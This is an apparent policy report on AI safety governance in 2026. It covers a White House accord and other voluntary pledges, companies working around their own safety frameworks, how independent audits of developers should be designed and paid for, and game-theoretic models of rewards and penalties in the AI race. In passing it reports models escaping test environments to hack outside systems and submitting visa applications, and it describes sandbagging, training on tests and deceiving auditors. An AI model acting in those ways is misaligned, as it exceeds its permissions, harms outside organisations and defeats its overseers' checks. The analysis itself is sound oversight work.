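All four companies found a way around a rule, or removed it, when following it might have delayed a release. Only Anthropic publicly gave competition as a reason. OpenAI pointed to ambiguous wording, Google to an existing evaluation and xAI to the purpose of its model. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, but OpenAI did not use that clause to defend itself in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

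These explanations are not conclusive, since companies have reasons to present themselves well. A company that was rushing to keep up with a rival might prefer to cite ambiguous wording, and Anthropic benefits from placing some of the blame on its competitors. The best evidence would be internal messages or minutes that record why managers made each decision.

There is a little evidence of this kind about OpenAI. On September 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives had wanted faster testing, according to company emails described in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. This is good evidence that OpenAI put speed ahead of caution, but a company can be in a hurry for reasons unrelated to careless rivals.

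The Midas Project searches for broken promises, so its list will contain few examples of promises that companies kept. Model Republic concludes that when companies write their own rules, the rules will converge on the weakest. That prediction is reasonable, and two analysts, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard inconvenient policies. But so far four companies have made different exceptions to different rules, so their rules are not yet converging.

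### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The most detailed of the recent pledges followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

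Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
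- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

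The accord added no legal requirements and no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Apart from publicity, including Trump's praise, the signers gained little that other companies don't get. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a federal policy of self-regulation as Washington's response to the safety failures, and that policy also benefits companies that did not sign. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but are not among the six, and the accord leaves them as free of new federal rules as the signers. Economists call this free-riding, which here means benefiting from others' compliance without taking on its burdens.

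In October the government's new AI task force took a firmer tone, telling companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behavior by their products (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The directive followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

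### The dates announced in December

The accord set no dates at first. The task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3, and the White House published them that evening. They appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
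| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check whether the company is complying |

The December reports list SpaceX where the September reports list xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the work due by the end of December also includes plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks. The task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum.

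News reports differ on whether the deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding but adds that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses one. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord itself nonbinding. The White House wrote only that companies "will aim" to meet the commitments, so "nonbinding" is the better description.

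Each company must hire an auditor by December 31, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The controls will monitor "critical areas" that nobody has yet defined, and companies have no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards. How companies choose and pay their auditors will also affect how much an audit is worth.

None of the accord's deadlines has passed, so it is too early to call it a success or a failure, but its prospects can be judged against the recommendations that Wang and colleagues drew from the 2023 commitments. They wanted promises to be precise, to suit each company's role and to allow the public to check them. The new dates make the accord more precise than its predecessor, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The fit with each company's role is less certain, because Nvidia is mainly a chip supplier but has the same tasks as OpenAI.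 Public checking is the weakest point, because the auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's own board and none of the five tasks requires the company to publish them.

### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two later pledges require less. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A signer that skipped outside testing could say it had not been appropriate, so a breach would be hard to prove.

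The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that organizes conferences, drafted the text. The signers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The ten principles include promises to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", to keep humans in control and to protect the environment. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Signers gain some good publicity and an association with the king, and they can easily claim to have followed principles this general.

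Companies appear to choose among pledges. OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three of the 2026 pledges. Google signed the accord and the Dumfries House Principles but not the Paris Call, and Microsoft signed the two European pledges but not the American one. OpenAI and Anthropic also had the two highest scores for the 2023 commitments. The sample is small, but it fits the suspicion that the companies most willing to make promises are those that find them easy to keep. A customer or regulator who treats a signature as proof of care could therefore be rewarding companies for something they were already doing.

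### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for slower development of frontier models, and many of them then took part in the White House meeting. Duball describes Amodei as the loudest of them. Around the same time, campaigners launched Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

One would expect such calls from companies in a collective action problem, but the calls are also easy to make. A company that is ahead might like everyone to slow down because it would keep its lead, and any company can gain a reputation for responsibility by asking for something it does not expect to get. On the day of the White House meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling its shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". It was reportedly seeking at least $30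 billion from private investors at the time, according to Basu.

The accord signed that day called for controls and audits but did not limit the speed of development. Basu sums up its terms as an instruction to signatories to press ahead, stay optimistic and police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start".

Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is more informative than any of these statements, because a delay costs money. It also counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which no company ever slows down alone. But six weeks is short, and Anthropic was near the front of the race, where pausing is easiest. A harder test would be whether a company that had fallen behind would also wait.

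### Evidence that standards have risen

The strongest evidence that industry safety norms have risen is the spread of safety frameworks from Anthropic to most of its rivals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve frontier developers published or updated one in 2025. Even xAI, which was late to adopt one, now has a written policy that includes a rule on honesty and a numerical limit, so critics can hold it to specific commitments.

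The timing helps a little to separate Anthropic's influence from that of the Seoul summit. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, five months before the summit, so the Seoul pledge cannot explain it. Many later frameworks came after governments had asked for them. If a careful leader's example caused the frameworks to spread, at least some companies must have acted without that pressure, and OpenAI is the best candidate.

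xAI, which was not part of the 2023 commitments, also signed the accord in 2026. This may not reflect a change of heart, because xAI was only a few months old in July 2023 and may not have been asked to sign then. The accord commits it to more specific duties than the 2023 signers had, including an outside audit and a review by an independent board committee. xAI had a failing safety grade last summer, and it will have moved closer to the leaders if it carries out these duties.

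Written standards have risen as more companies have adopted safety frameworks, but the standard they follow in practice may not have risen too. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain, with few outside assessments of whether companies comply. Several companies have also found exceptions to their own rules. No one has scored the same companies twice on the 2023 commitments, so it is unclear whether the industry has become more or less careful overall since then.

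Wang and colleagues published all 480 of their judgments with the evidence for each, so another team could fairly easily apply the same 30 indicators to the companies' current documents. If the high scorers had fallen towards the low scorers since 2024, the claim that careless developers set the norm would have much better support than it has now. If the low scorers had risen, it would be worth finding out which of them had faced a law, a demanding customer or a public ranking in the meantime, because a reward scheme would be meant to reproduce those pressures.

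## Decide what to reward and how to verify it

Developers will do more of whatever a scheme rewards, so the first design choice is what to measure. A scheme can reward developers for following a process, getting good test results, spending money on safety or avoiding harm.

| What earns the reward | What outsiders can observe | How a developer can game it | How quickly the evidence ages |
|---|---|---|---|
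| Following a process | Release checklists, records of decisions, interviews with staff | Write the documents but ignore them when making decisions | Slowly, so a yearly or half-yearly check may be enough |
| A test result | The model's score | Train the model on the test, or submit a safer version than customers get | Within days or weeks, as the model and its settings change |
| Money spent | Accounts and records of computing use | Relabel ordinary engineering as safety work | Spending records stay accurate but say little about current protection |
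| Harm avoided | Incidents, complaints and lawsuits | Hide incidents or define them narrowly | The evidence often arrives years after the decisions that caused the harm |

The public cares most about avoiding harm, and harm avoided is a workable measure when the harms are frequent. Bova (2024), in *Both eyes open*, gives examples of audits that measure a system's effects on people, such as racial bias in predictions of reoffending and gambling ads served to children. Avoiding rare disasters is much harder to reward this way. Suppose a careless developer has a 5% chance of a serious accident each year. It has a 77% chance of going five years without one, so a scheme that paid for clean records over that period would probably pay it.

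Safety spending is easy to count but is a poor measure of protection. A scheme that rewarded it would pay a company that wastes its safety budget more than one that achieves the same protection for less money. In Gan's model, labs that had to devote more computing power to safety also raced faster, which cancelled part of the benefit.

A high score on a safety test may have little to do with safety, even though test results look more objective. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of their general capability, and found that many of the safety scores rose with capability. For example, a model that knows more facts will tend to do better on a test of truthfulness even if its developer did nothing to make it more honest. Rewarding that score would encourage developers to build more capable models, which they were already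 racing to do. It would be better to compare each model's safety score with those of similarly capable models and reward only the difference.

Developers can also game a good test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that models can overfit to well-known tests, or sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming to stay below a danger threshold. They want auditors to keep some tests private and companies to promise not to look at or train on them. Auditors could also plant marked data in a test to check later whether a developer had trained a model on it.

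Checking a company's processes is the most practical way to measure how well it guards against rare disasters, because an inspector can see whether the company protects its model weights even if nobody has tried to steal them. But following a process is only indirect evidence of safety. A reasonable scheme would reward companies for following processes meant to prevent rare disasters, test whether those processes work, and count incidents where harm is frequent enough to measure.

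### How independent verification works

An independent verification organization (IVO) is an outside body, approved by a government, that checks whether an AI developer or system meets a standard. California and Connecticut have set up IVO schemes that developers may use voluntarily. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly outside audit from 2028, though its law does not set up a system for approving the auditors. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose a detailed procedure:

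1. Lawmakers decide which uses need a check. A model that screens job applicants might need one, while the same model drafting emails might not.
2. Before testing, the IVO writes a plan that names the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the methods and the evidence it needs. It records and justifies any later change.
3. The developer provides technical documents, test records and access to the system and staff. Organizations that use the system provide logs and complaints. If a company objects to a request, it proposes an alternative, and an arbitrator decides.
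4. The IVO runs or supervises the tests and issues a finding with the evidence for it.
5. The developer can correct problems or dispute the finding. The IVO retests any fixes, and unresolved disputes stay visible in the record.

The IVO can also find that it had too little evidence to judge. Without this option, a developer might do better by withholding a damaging document than by handing it over. Michigan's state auditors lacked evidence they needed when they examined an automated system at the unemployment insurance agency, which relied on an outside developer for its data and failed to supply what they needed. A reward scheme should treat "insufficient evidence" as a failure to qualify, so that a developer doesn't get the reward if it withholds the evidence needed to judge it.

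Each finding covers one version of a system in one use, under stated conditions, and lists what the IVO did not examine. It does not apply to the developer's other models or brand. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and the body that oversees IVOs, and publish a short statement of the result and its limits.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because such narrow findings can mislead. An auditor might correctly conclude that a company's best-known product is safe while a riskier model runs inside the company with fewer safeguards. A company might also protect its public service well but store its model weights on poorly guarded servers.

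Both approaches can work if the reward has the same scope as the finding. A finding about one product could justify a public agency buying that product, but a benefit for the whole company, such as less frequent inspections, needs evidence about the whole company.

### What should trigger a new check

A small change can make a finding obsolete. A developer might give a model a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues recommend three kinds of follow-up:

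- Auditors examine slow-moving things, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year.
- A major training run, a release or a serious incident triggers a review.
- Software continuously monitors how the public system behaves and alerts auditors when it changes.

Each certificate should list the conditions it depends on, and lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of them no longer holds. A change in use can also effectively change the system. Kalkar and colleagues would not automatically extend a finding to a new group of users, a new country or a different workflow.

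It is hard to decide which changes to a model are large enough to warrant a new audit, and there is no agreed test yet. Leading labs release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a developer could release six models between yearly audits. A full audit of every minor update would be wasteful, but leaving the decision to the developer invites disputes like the one over Google's Deep Think. An auditor should decide, using criteria shown to the developer in advance.

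### How much confidence an audit gives

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the last column gives their expectations as of January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor does | What it can still miss | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
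| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks and sees some internal documents | Hidden systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months on deeper tests, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas it did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Has full access for several years and can examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
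| AAL-4, very high | Verifies continuously, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Even AAL-2 assumes that the company is not actively deceiving its auditors. That is a fair assumption when little depends on the result, but a large reward gives a company more reason to deceive. Larger rewards should therefore require higher levels of assurance, which is an argument for keeping rewards modest until AAL-3 is feasible.

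A cost of a million dollars is trivial to the largest companies, which spend billions on computing, but it could keep a small startup out of the scheme.

Evaluators' access is improving. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with privileges similar to an employee's. But Kalkar and colleagues report that there are already tensions over what the evaluators may publish. They also find Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" too vague.

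### When the developer chooses and pays

Developers now choose, and often pay, the outsiders who evaluate their models. An evaluator that reports problems may lose the next contract. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to soften its findings, because it needs the developer's permission to test the next model.

The same arrangement failed badly in finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling. If one agency refused to give the top rating, a bank could take its business to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors who relied on those ratings lost money when the housing market collapsed.

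AI auditors may be even more dependent on their clients, because there are few frontier developers. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to its independence. If an auditor's only clients were the six companies in the White House accord and they all paid equal fees, each would provide about 17%. Many AI experts also own shares in the companies they would be judging. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and require everyone else on the team to disclose them.

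Personal ties are harder to regulate. Evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, former employers and ideas about which risks matter. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

The White House accord leaves most of these problems open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it requires an outside assessment but does not define who may carry one out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One signer could hire a demanding auditor with wide access while another hired the firm that had designed its safeguards, and both would have kept the promise. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would profit from stricter rules, but the accord does omit these definitions. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally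 binding’ AI pact is not enough*, also objects that companies may define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Khanna (2026), a member of Congress who represents Silicon Valley, complained that the accord had no penalties or timeline, and noted that airlines aren't allowed to certify their own planes. The dates announced in December partly address the missing timeline. They may also lead companies to choose worse auditors, since each company has to hire one by the end of the month and the accord sets no minimum standard for auditors.

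Without such a standard, auditors could end up in a race much like the developers', because a firm that cuts corners has lower costs and can undercut one that does the work properly. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues for rules partly for this reason.

### Separate the auditor from the developer's money

Kalkar and colleagues would require AI companies to pay into a common fund. An independent administrator would collect the fees, choose an IVO for each job and pay it. IVOs would bid by submitting evaluation plans, and the administrator would compare prices only among IVOs with the right skills and security. A developer could not pick its own IVO, but could object to one with a documented conflict of interest.

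Compulsory fees have precedents. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, and public companies fund the board that oversees their auditors. But those companies still hire their own auditors, so the second example supports only part of the proposal. Voluntary funds are weaker. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

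The administrator would pay IVOs for completing stages of the work, whatever they found. IVOs could not sell advice to the companies they evaluate, and part of the fund would pay for other IVOs to repeat some evaluations.

Brundage and colleagues also think someone other than the developer should pay auditors, and they would require this at AAL-3. But they do not endorse a particular payment system, because there is little evidence on which works best. Insurers are one possible payer, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk.

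Auditors also need something to lose if they approve an unsafe system. Kalkar and colleagues would make an IVO redo unsupported work at its own expense, and suspend or remove its approval after serious or repeated failures. Courts could go further and make a negligent auditor pay damages. But a federal draft bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct, so an IVO could not be sued for carelessness.

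Auditors may need some protection from liability. An auditor that earns $1 million for an audit can't pay for a disaster that costs $1 billion, and the threat of being sued for one might drive good firms out of the market. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors only if they follow established best practices, which would leave careless ones liable.

### Pay auditors for vigilance

Bova found that paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch can destroy the market for good auditing, using a version of Han and colleagues' race model with 50 developers and 50 auditors.

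Each auditor chooses whether to be thorough or lax. A thorough auditor catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time in the main example but loses 1 unit of profit, because good tools and staff are expensive. A lax auditor catches nobody and breaks even. A developer caught being unsafe has to slow down, so it may lose the race. Developers can tell which auditors are thorough, though the government can't, and many learn to behave safely only when their auditor is thorough.

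Suppose the government has 1.2 units to spend on each audit, and developers adapt to their auditors in this way. The auditors then earn:

| Payment rule | Thorough auditor | Lax auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to every auditor, unconditionally | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 for each unsafe developer caught | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 to every auditor, returned if it missed an unsafe developer | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty pays auditors for catching unsafe developers, but thorough auditors scare developers into behaving safely and then have nobody to catch. They lose money, so they become lax, and developers go back to being unsafe. A larger bounty does not help, because thorough auditors still have nobody to catch. Bova calls this an adversarial incentive.

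Under the third rule, which Bova calls a vigilant incentive, the government pays every auditor but takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behavior. A thorough auditor earns more than a lax one, because it gets paid for deterring developers as well as catching them. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough, which is 1 in this example. Combining the two incentives worked less well than using the vigilant one alone.

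In the simulations, vigilant incentives made developers safer in much of the dilemma zone, although some auditors still became complacent. Very large payments or very high detection rates could slow developers down where the risks were low. The benefits were smaller with only about ten developers, which is closer to the real number at the frontier.

The scheme also depends on the government finding out what auditors missed. Suppose that it discovers only a fraction d of the misses. A lax auditor then keeps the payment, g, with probability 1 − d, and being thorough is more profitable only if

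g − 1 > (1 − d) × g

which simplifies to g > 1/d. If the government discovers half of the misses, the payment has to exceed 2, and if it discovers a tenth, the payment has to exceed 10. Many failures in frontier AI may never become public, so waiting for accidents would make this expensive. Kalkar and colleagues would have the body that oversees IVOs inspect a random selection of their audits, which could raise d without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

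Bova's model matches developers with auditors, so it leaves out developers who shop around for a lax auditor. A vigilant incentive therefore also needs a third party to assign the auditors.

### When good paperwork hides weak protection

Even an honest auditor can certify the wrong thing. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that sells an AI system to a business customer. The seller chooses how much to document its system and open it to inspection, and separately how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer buys only if the documentation reaches a required minimum.

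The seller documents only the minimum required, because anything more would cost money and make it easier to prove that the system had caused harm. How much it spends on protection depends on how likely it is to be penalized, which depends partly on whether the customer keeps watching for problems. Once the customer has built its work around the system, switching to another seller is expensive. Complaining then achieves less, so the customer watches less closely, the regulator gets less evidence and the seller spends less on protection. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, in which the seller meets every visible requirement but protects people less than it should.

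In their worked example, harm has a 60% chance of occurring if the seller does nothing to prevent it:

| Setting | Documentation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is expensive, no independent audit | 0.2 | 37% |
| Switching is cheaper, no independent audit | 0.2 | 27% |
| Switching is cheaper, strong independent audit | 0.2 | 0% |

The documentation is identical in all three settings, so a reward for documentation would pay the seller the same amount in each. The last row may overstate the effect of cheaper switching, since Burnat and Davidson's formula implies that a strong enough audit would eliminate the harm in this example even if switching stayed expensive.

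They recommend four remedies:

- Give independent auditors a right of access that the seller can't restrict.
- Make it easier for customers to move their data and tools to another seller.
- Require companies to report incidents, and follow up on the reports.
- Make companies liable for the harm that occurs, even when nobody can show what was wrong inside the system.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model has only one seller, so it can't show how competition or reputation would change the result. It also assumes that independent audits lead to real penalties. Burnat and Davidson accept that an audit can become a formality too, and would then add little. Their explanation still fits what Wang and colleagues found in the White House commitments, where companies reported on their models far more reliably than they gave evidence of costly protections.

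### Questions to ask about a certificate

A certificate deserves a reward only if these questions have good answers:

- Does it name the version, settings and use that the auditor checked, and do they match what customers have now?
- Does it cover as much as the reward does? A certificate for one product shouldn't earn a benefit for the whole company.
- Did the auditor examine actual protections, or mainly documents that the developer wrote?
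- Did the auditor choose the tests, and could the developer have trained its model on them?
- What did the developer refuse to show, and could the auditor have detected deliberate deception?
- Who chose and paid the auditor, and what else does the auditor sell to the developer?
- When does the certificate expire, and which changes would cancel it sooner?
- Does anyone recheck the auditor's work, and what does the auditor lose if it was wrong?

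## Choose between reward and penalty, and set the size of the reward

A certificate changes behavior only if earning it has consequences. A government or customer can pay the developers that earn one or penalize those that don't. In the simplest case, both work equally well. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017) point out in *Carrots vs. Sticks* that someone who can comply for $99 will do so either to earn $100 or to avoid losing $100. The choice matters when companies can refuse to take part, auditors make mistakes, or the payer's budget is limited.

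### Rewards and penalties in the race model

In the race model of Han and colleagues, the dilemma zone covers setback risks (p_r) from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s), where s is a careless developer's speed and a careful one's speed is 1. In the extended model, careful developers can try to shrink this zone themselves. They can speed up a careful rival by s_β, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. They can also slow down a careless rival by s_β, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it. Either action reduces their own speed by s_α.

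Two developers that reward each other both move at 1 + s_β − s_α. Against a careless rival, a rewarding developer has nobody to reward and loses the race as before. Care therefore spreads when

(1 + s_β − s_α) × B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3 × s × B/(2W)

which simplifies to

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the dilemma zone starts at a risk of 0.33. The table shows where it ends for different net gains (s_β − s_α).

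| Net gain in speed | Speed of two developers that reward each other | Care spreads above a risk of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 |

Developers get the reward only when both are careful, so it doesn't help a careful developer facing a careless one. A net gain of 2 eliminates the dilemma zone, but that is a huge reward because it triples a careful developer's speed. A net gain of 0.5 makes developers that reward each other as fast as careless ones, but it leaves three quarters of the zone in place.

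Rewards have no effect unless they add more speed to the recipient than they take from the giver. Penalties can work even when they slow the punisher as much as the target. With s = 1.5 and a race of 100 rounds, a penalty that takes 1.125 off both speeds brings the punisher to a halt and leaves the careless developer at a quarter of its speed, yet it still lowers the threshold from 0.78 to about 0.56. A penalty that takes 1.5 off both speeds stops both developers and closes the dilemma zone, because two careful developers still finish normally while a careless one can no longer gain from meeting a punisher.

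In simulations, penalties usually reduced careless play in the dilemma zone at least as well as rewards did. Rewards did better when the giver lost a lot but the recipient gained far more. For example, at a risk of 0.75, rewards did better when the recipient gained 3 and the giver lost 1.5.

Penalties did worse than rewards where the risk was low. If penalties were strong and easy to impose, developers became careful even when they would have been better off collectively if they had been careless. Rewards did not have this effect. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. They think penalties may work better when the danger is clearly high from the start, as with new aircraft or medical products.

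The model leaves out harm to outsiders, which weakens this argument for rewards. Counting that harm would make care worthwhile in much of the low-risk zone too. The 2026 experiments also leave it out, even in the races that Pham and colleagues ran with more than two companies.

The model also fixes the prize, the speed advantage and the strength of each incentive in advance, so a company can't lobby for a larger reward or find a cheaper way to qualify. Its developers are either always careful or always careless, but people are more flexible. When Fernández Domingos and Han modeled the results of their experiment, they added two strategies that copy the opponent's last move.

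### Why an outside institution should pay

Developers that reward each other are easy to exploit. With a boost of 3 that costs the giver 1.5, and the same prize and race length as in the earlier examples, two developers that reward each other earn 126 each per round. If one stays careful but stops giving rewards, it still receives the boost, wins the whole prize and earns 401, while the other earns 1.

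Other developers copy the one that earns more by not giving rewards, so the rewards disappear. Careless developers then take over until rewarding becomes worthwhile again and the cycle restarts. Rewarders are always rare in this model, although they help careful developers spread. When some developers reward and others punish, the punishers displace the rewarders.

An institution outside the race doesn't have this problem, because it can't fall behind. It can also reward a careful developer whose rival is careless. Suppose a government adds g to the speed of every careful developer. Once 1 + g is greater than s, a careful developer beats a careless one and takes the prize. With s = 1.5, a boost of just over 0.5 is enough at any level of risk, whereas developers needed a net gain of 2 when they rewarded each other.

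This calculation leaves out what the boost costs and assumes that the government always knows who is careful. But it suggests that a time-saving benefit, such as early access to new chips, could be worth more to a racing developer than the same amount of money.

### Commitments backed by sanctions

Another option is to penalize only companies that have agreed to it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) lets each developer in the race promise to be careful. The promise takes effect only if both developers make it. If one of them then breaks it, its rival or an institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to promise can be careless without penalty.

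With s = 1.5, most developers refused to sign the agreement and were careless when the risk was low. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, most signed, complied and punished those who signed but didn't comply. At higher risks, most were careful without signing. The agreement therefore improved safety in the dilemma zone without making developers careful where care is wasteful in the model. Results were similar when an institution did the punishing. When punishment was inefficient, some developers signed and then broke the agreement.

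Signers are careful only with other signers. If a rival refuses to sign, they become careless too, so refusing gives it no head start. This is why developers don't all refuse. But it means the agreement depends on a threat to be more careless, which is a serious weakness when carelessness endangers the public. OpenAI's right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model works in a similar way. The theoretical model also pairs developers off, whereas in a real industry one company's refusal could give all the others a reason to drop their promises.

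The White House accord sets no penalty for breaking its commitments, so this model gives little reason to expect signers to keep them.

An institution that enforces a commitment has to decide whether to spend its money on rewards or penalties. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) compares the two in a simpler game, played only once. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Players can first sign a commitment to cooperate, and each pair of signers shares the cost of setting it up.

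With a budget of 2 per player, signing and keeping the commitment tended to spread when the setup cost was below 6 under rewards, but only when it was below 2 under penalties. Penalties apply only to players who have signed, so anyone put off by the setup cost can avoid them by not signing. Rewards give players a reason to sign. Penalties did slightly better only when both the budget and the setup cost were small.

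Spending part of the budget on rewarding players just for signing also helped, particularly when the rest went on penalties. But if too much went on these rewards, players signed for the money and then cheated. Han assumed that a given sum has the same effect whether it is spent on rewards or penalties, and acknowledged that rewards may cost more when most players comply.

Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, applied the idea to firms choosing between two technologies, where both do better if they choose different ones. Rewards increased successful coordination by up to 31 percentage points more than penalties, but with other budgets and ways of dividing them, penalties were ahead by up to 11 points. These results are more mixed than the paper's summary, which describes rewards as consistently better. Spending more of the budget on signing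 reduced coordination when the more profitable technology had a large advantage, but when its advantage was smaller, rewards worked well until more than 90% of the budget went on signing. The game is not about safety, so it is weak evidence about AI developers, but it suggests testing how to split a budget before fixing the split in a rule.

Rewards do well in these two models largely because players can opt out of penalties. A law that binds every developer removes most of that advantage, at least within the country that passes it.

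### How large the reward has to be

A reward has to make careful work more profitable than pretending to be careful. Let C be the compliance cost and R the reward. Let a be the probability that a careful company gets the certificate, and q the probability that a careless one gets it anyway (a no longer means what it did in Askell and colleagues' inequality). A careful company expects to earn a × R − C, and a careless one expects q × R. The reward can change a company's conduct only if

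(a − q) × R ≥ C

so the smallest reward that works is C/(a − q). Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest derive the same rule from the two mistakes an auditor can make. If the payer checks only half of the companies, chosen at random, the reward has to double.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that compliance costs a company $120 million a year, and that a careful company passes 95% of the time and a careless one 35% of the time. The reward then has to be at least $200 million, which is $120 million divided by 0.6, the difference between the two pass rates. A reward of $150 million is more than the cost of complying but would still fail, because a careful company would expect to keep $22.5 million after its costs, while a careless one would expect $52.5 million.

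The reward has to grow quickly as the checks get weaker:

| Chance that a careless company passes | Smallest reward that works | Average payment to a careless company |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $133 million | $7 million |
| 35% | $200 million | $70 million |
| 65% | $400 million | $260 million |
| 85% | $1,200 million | $1,020 million |

In the last row, the payer would do better to fix the audit than to increase the reward. Better audits can also pay for themselves in much earlier rows. Reducing q from 35% to 5% would save about $63 million a year for each careful company, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their most demanding audits would cost several million. Nobody knows how much a given audit would reduce q, but a small reduction would be enough to cover its cost.

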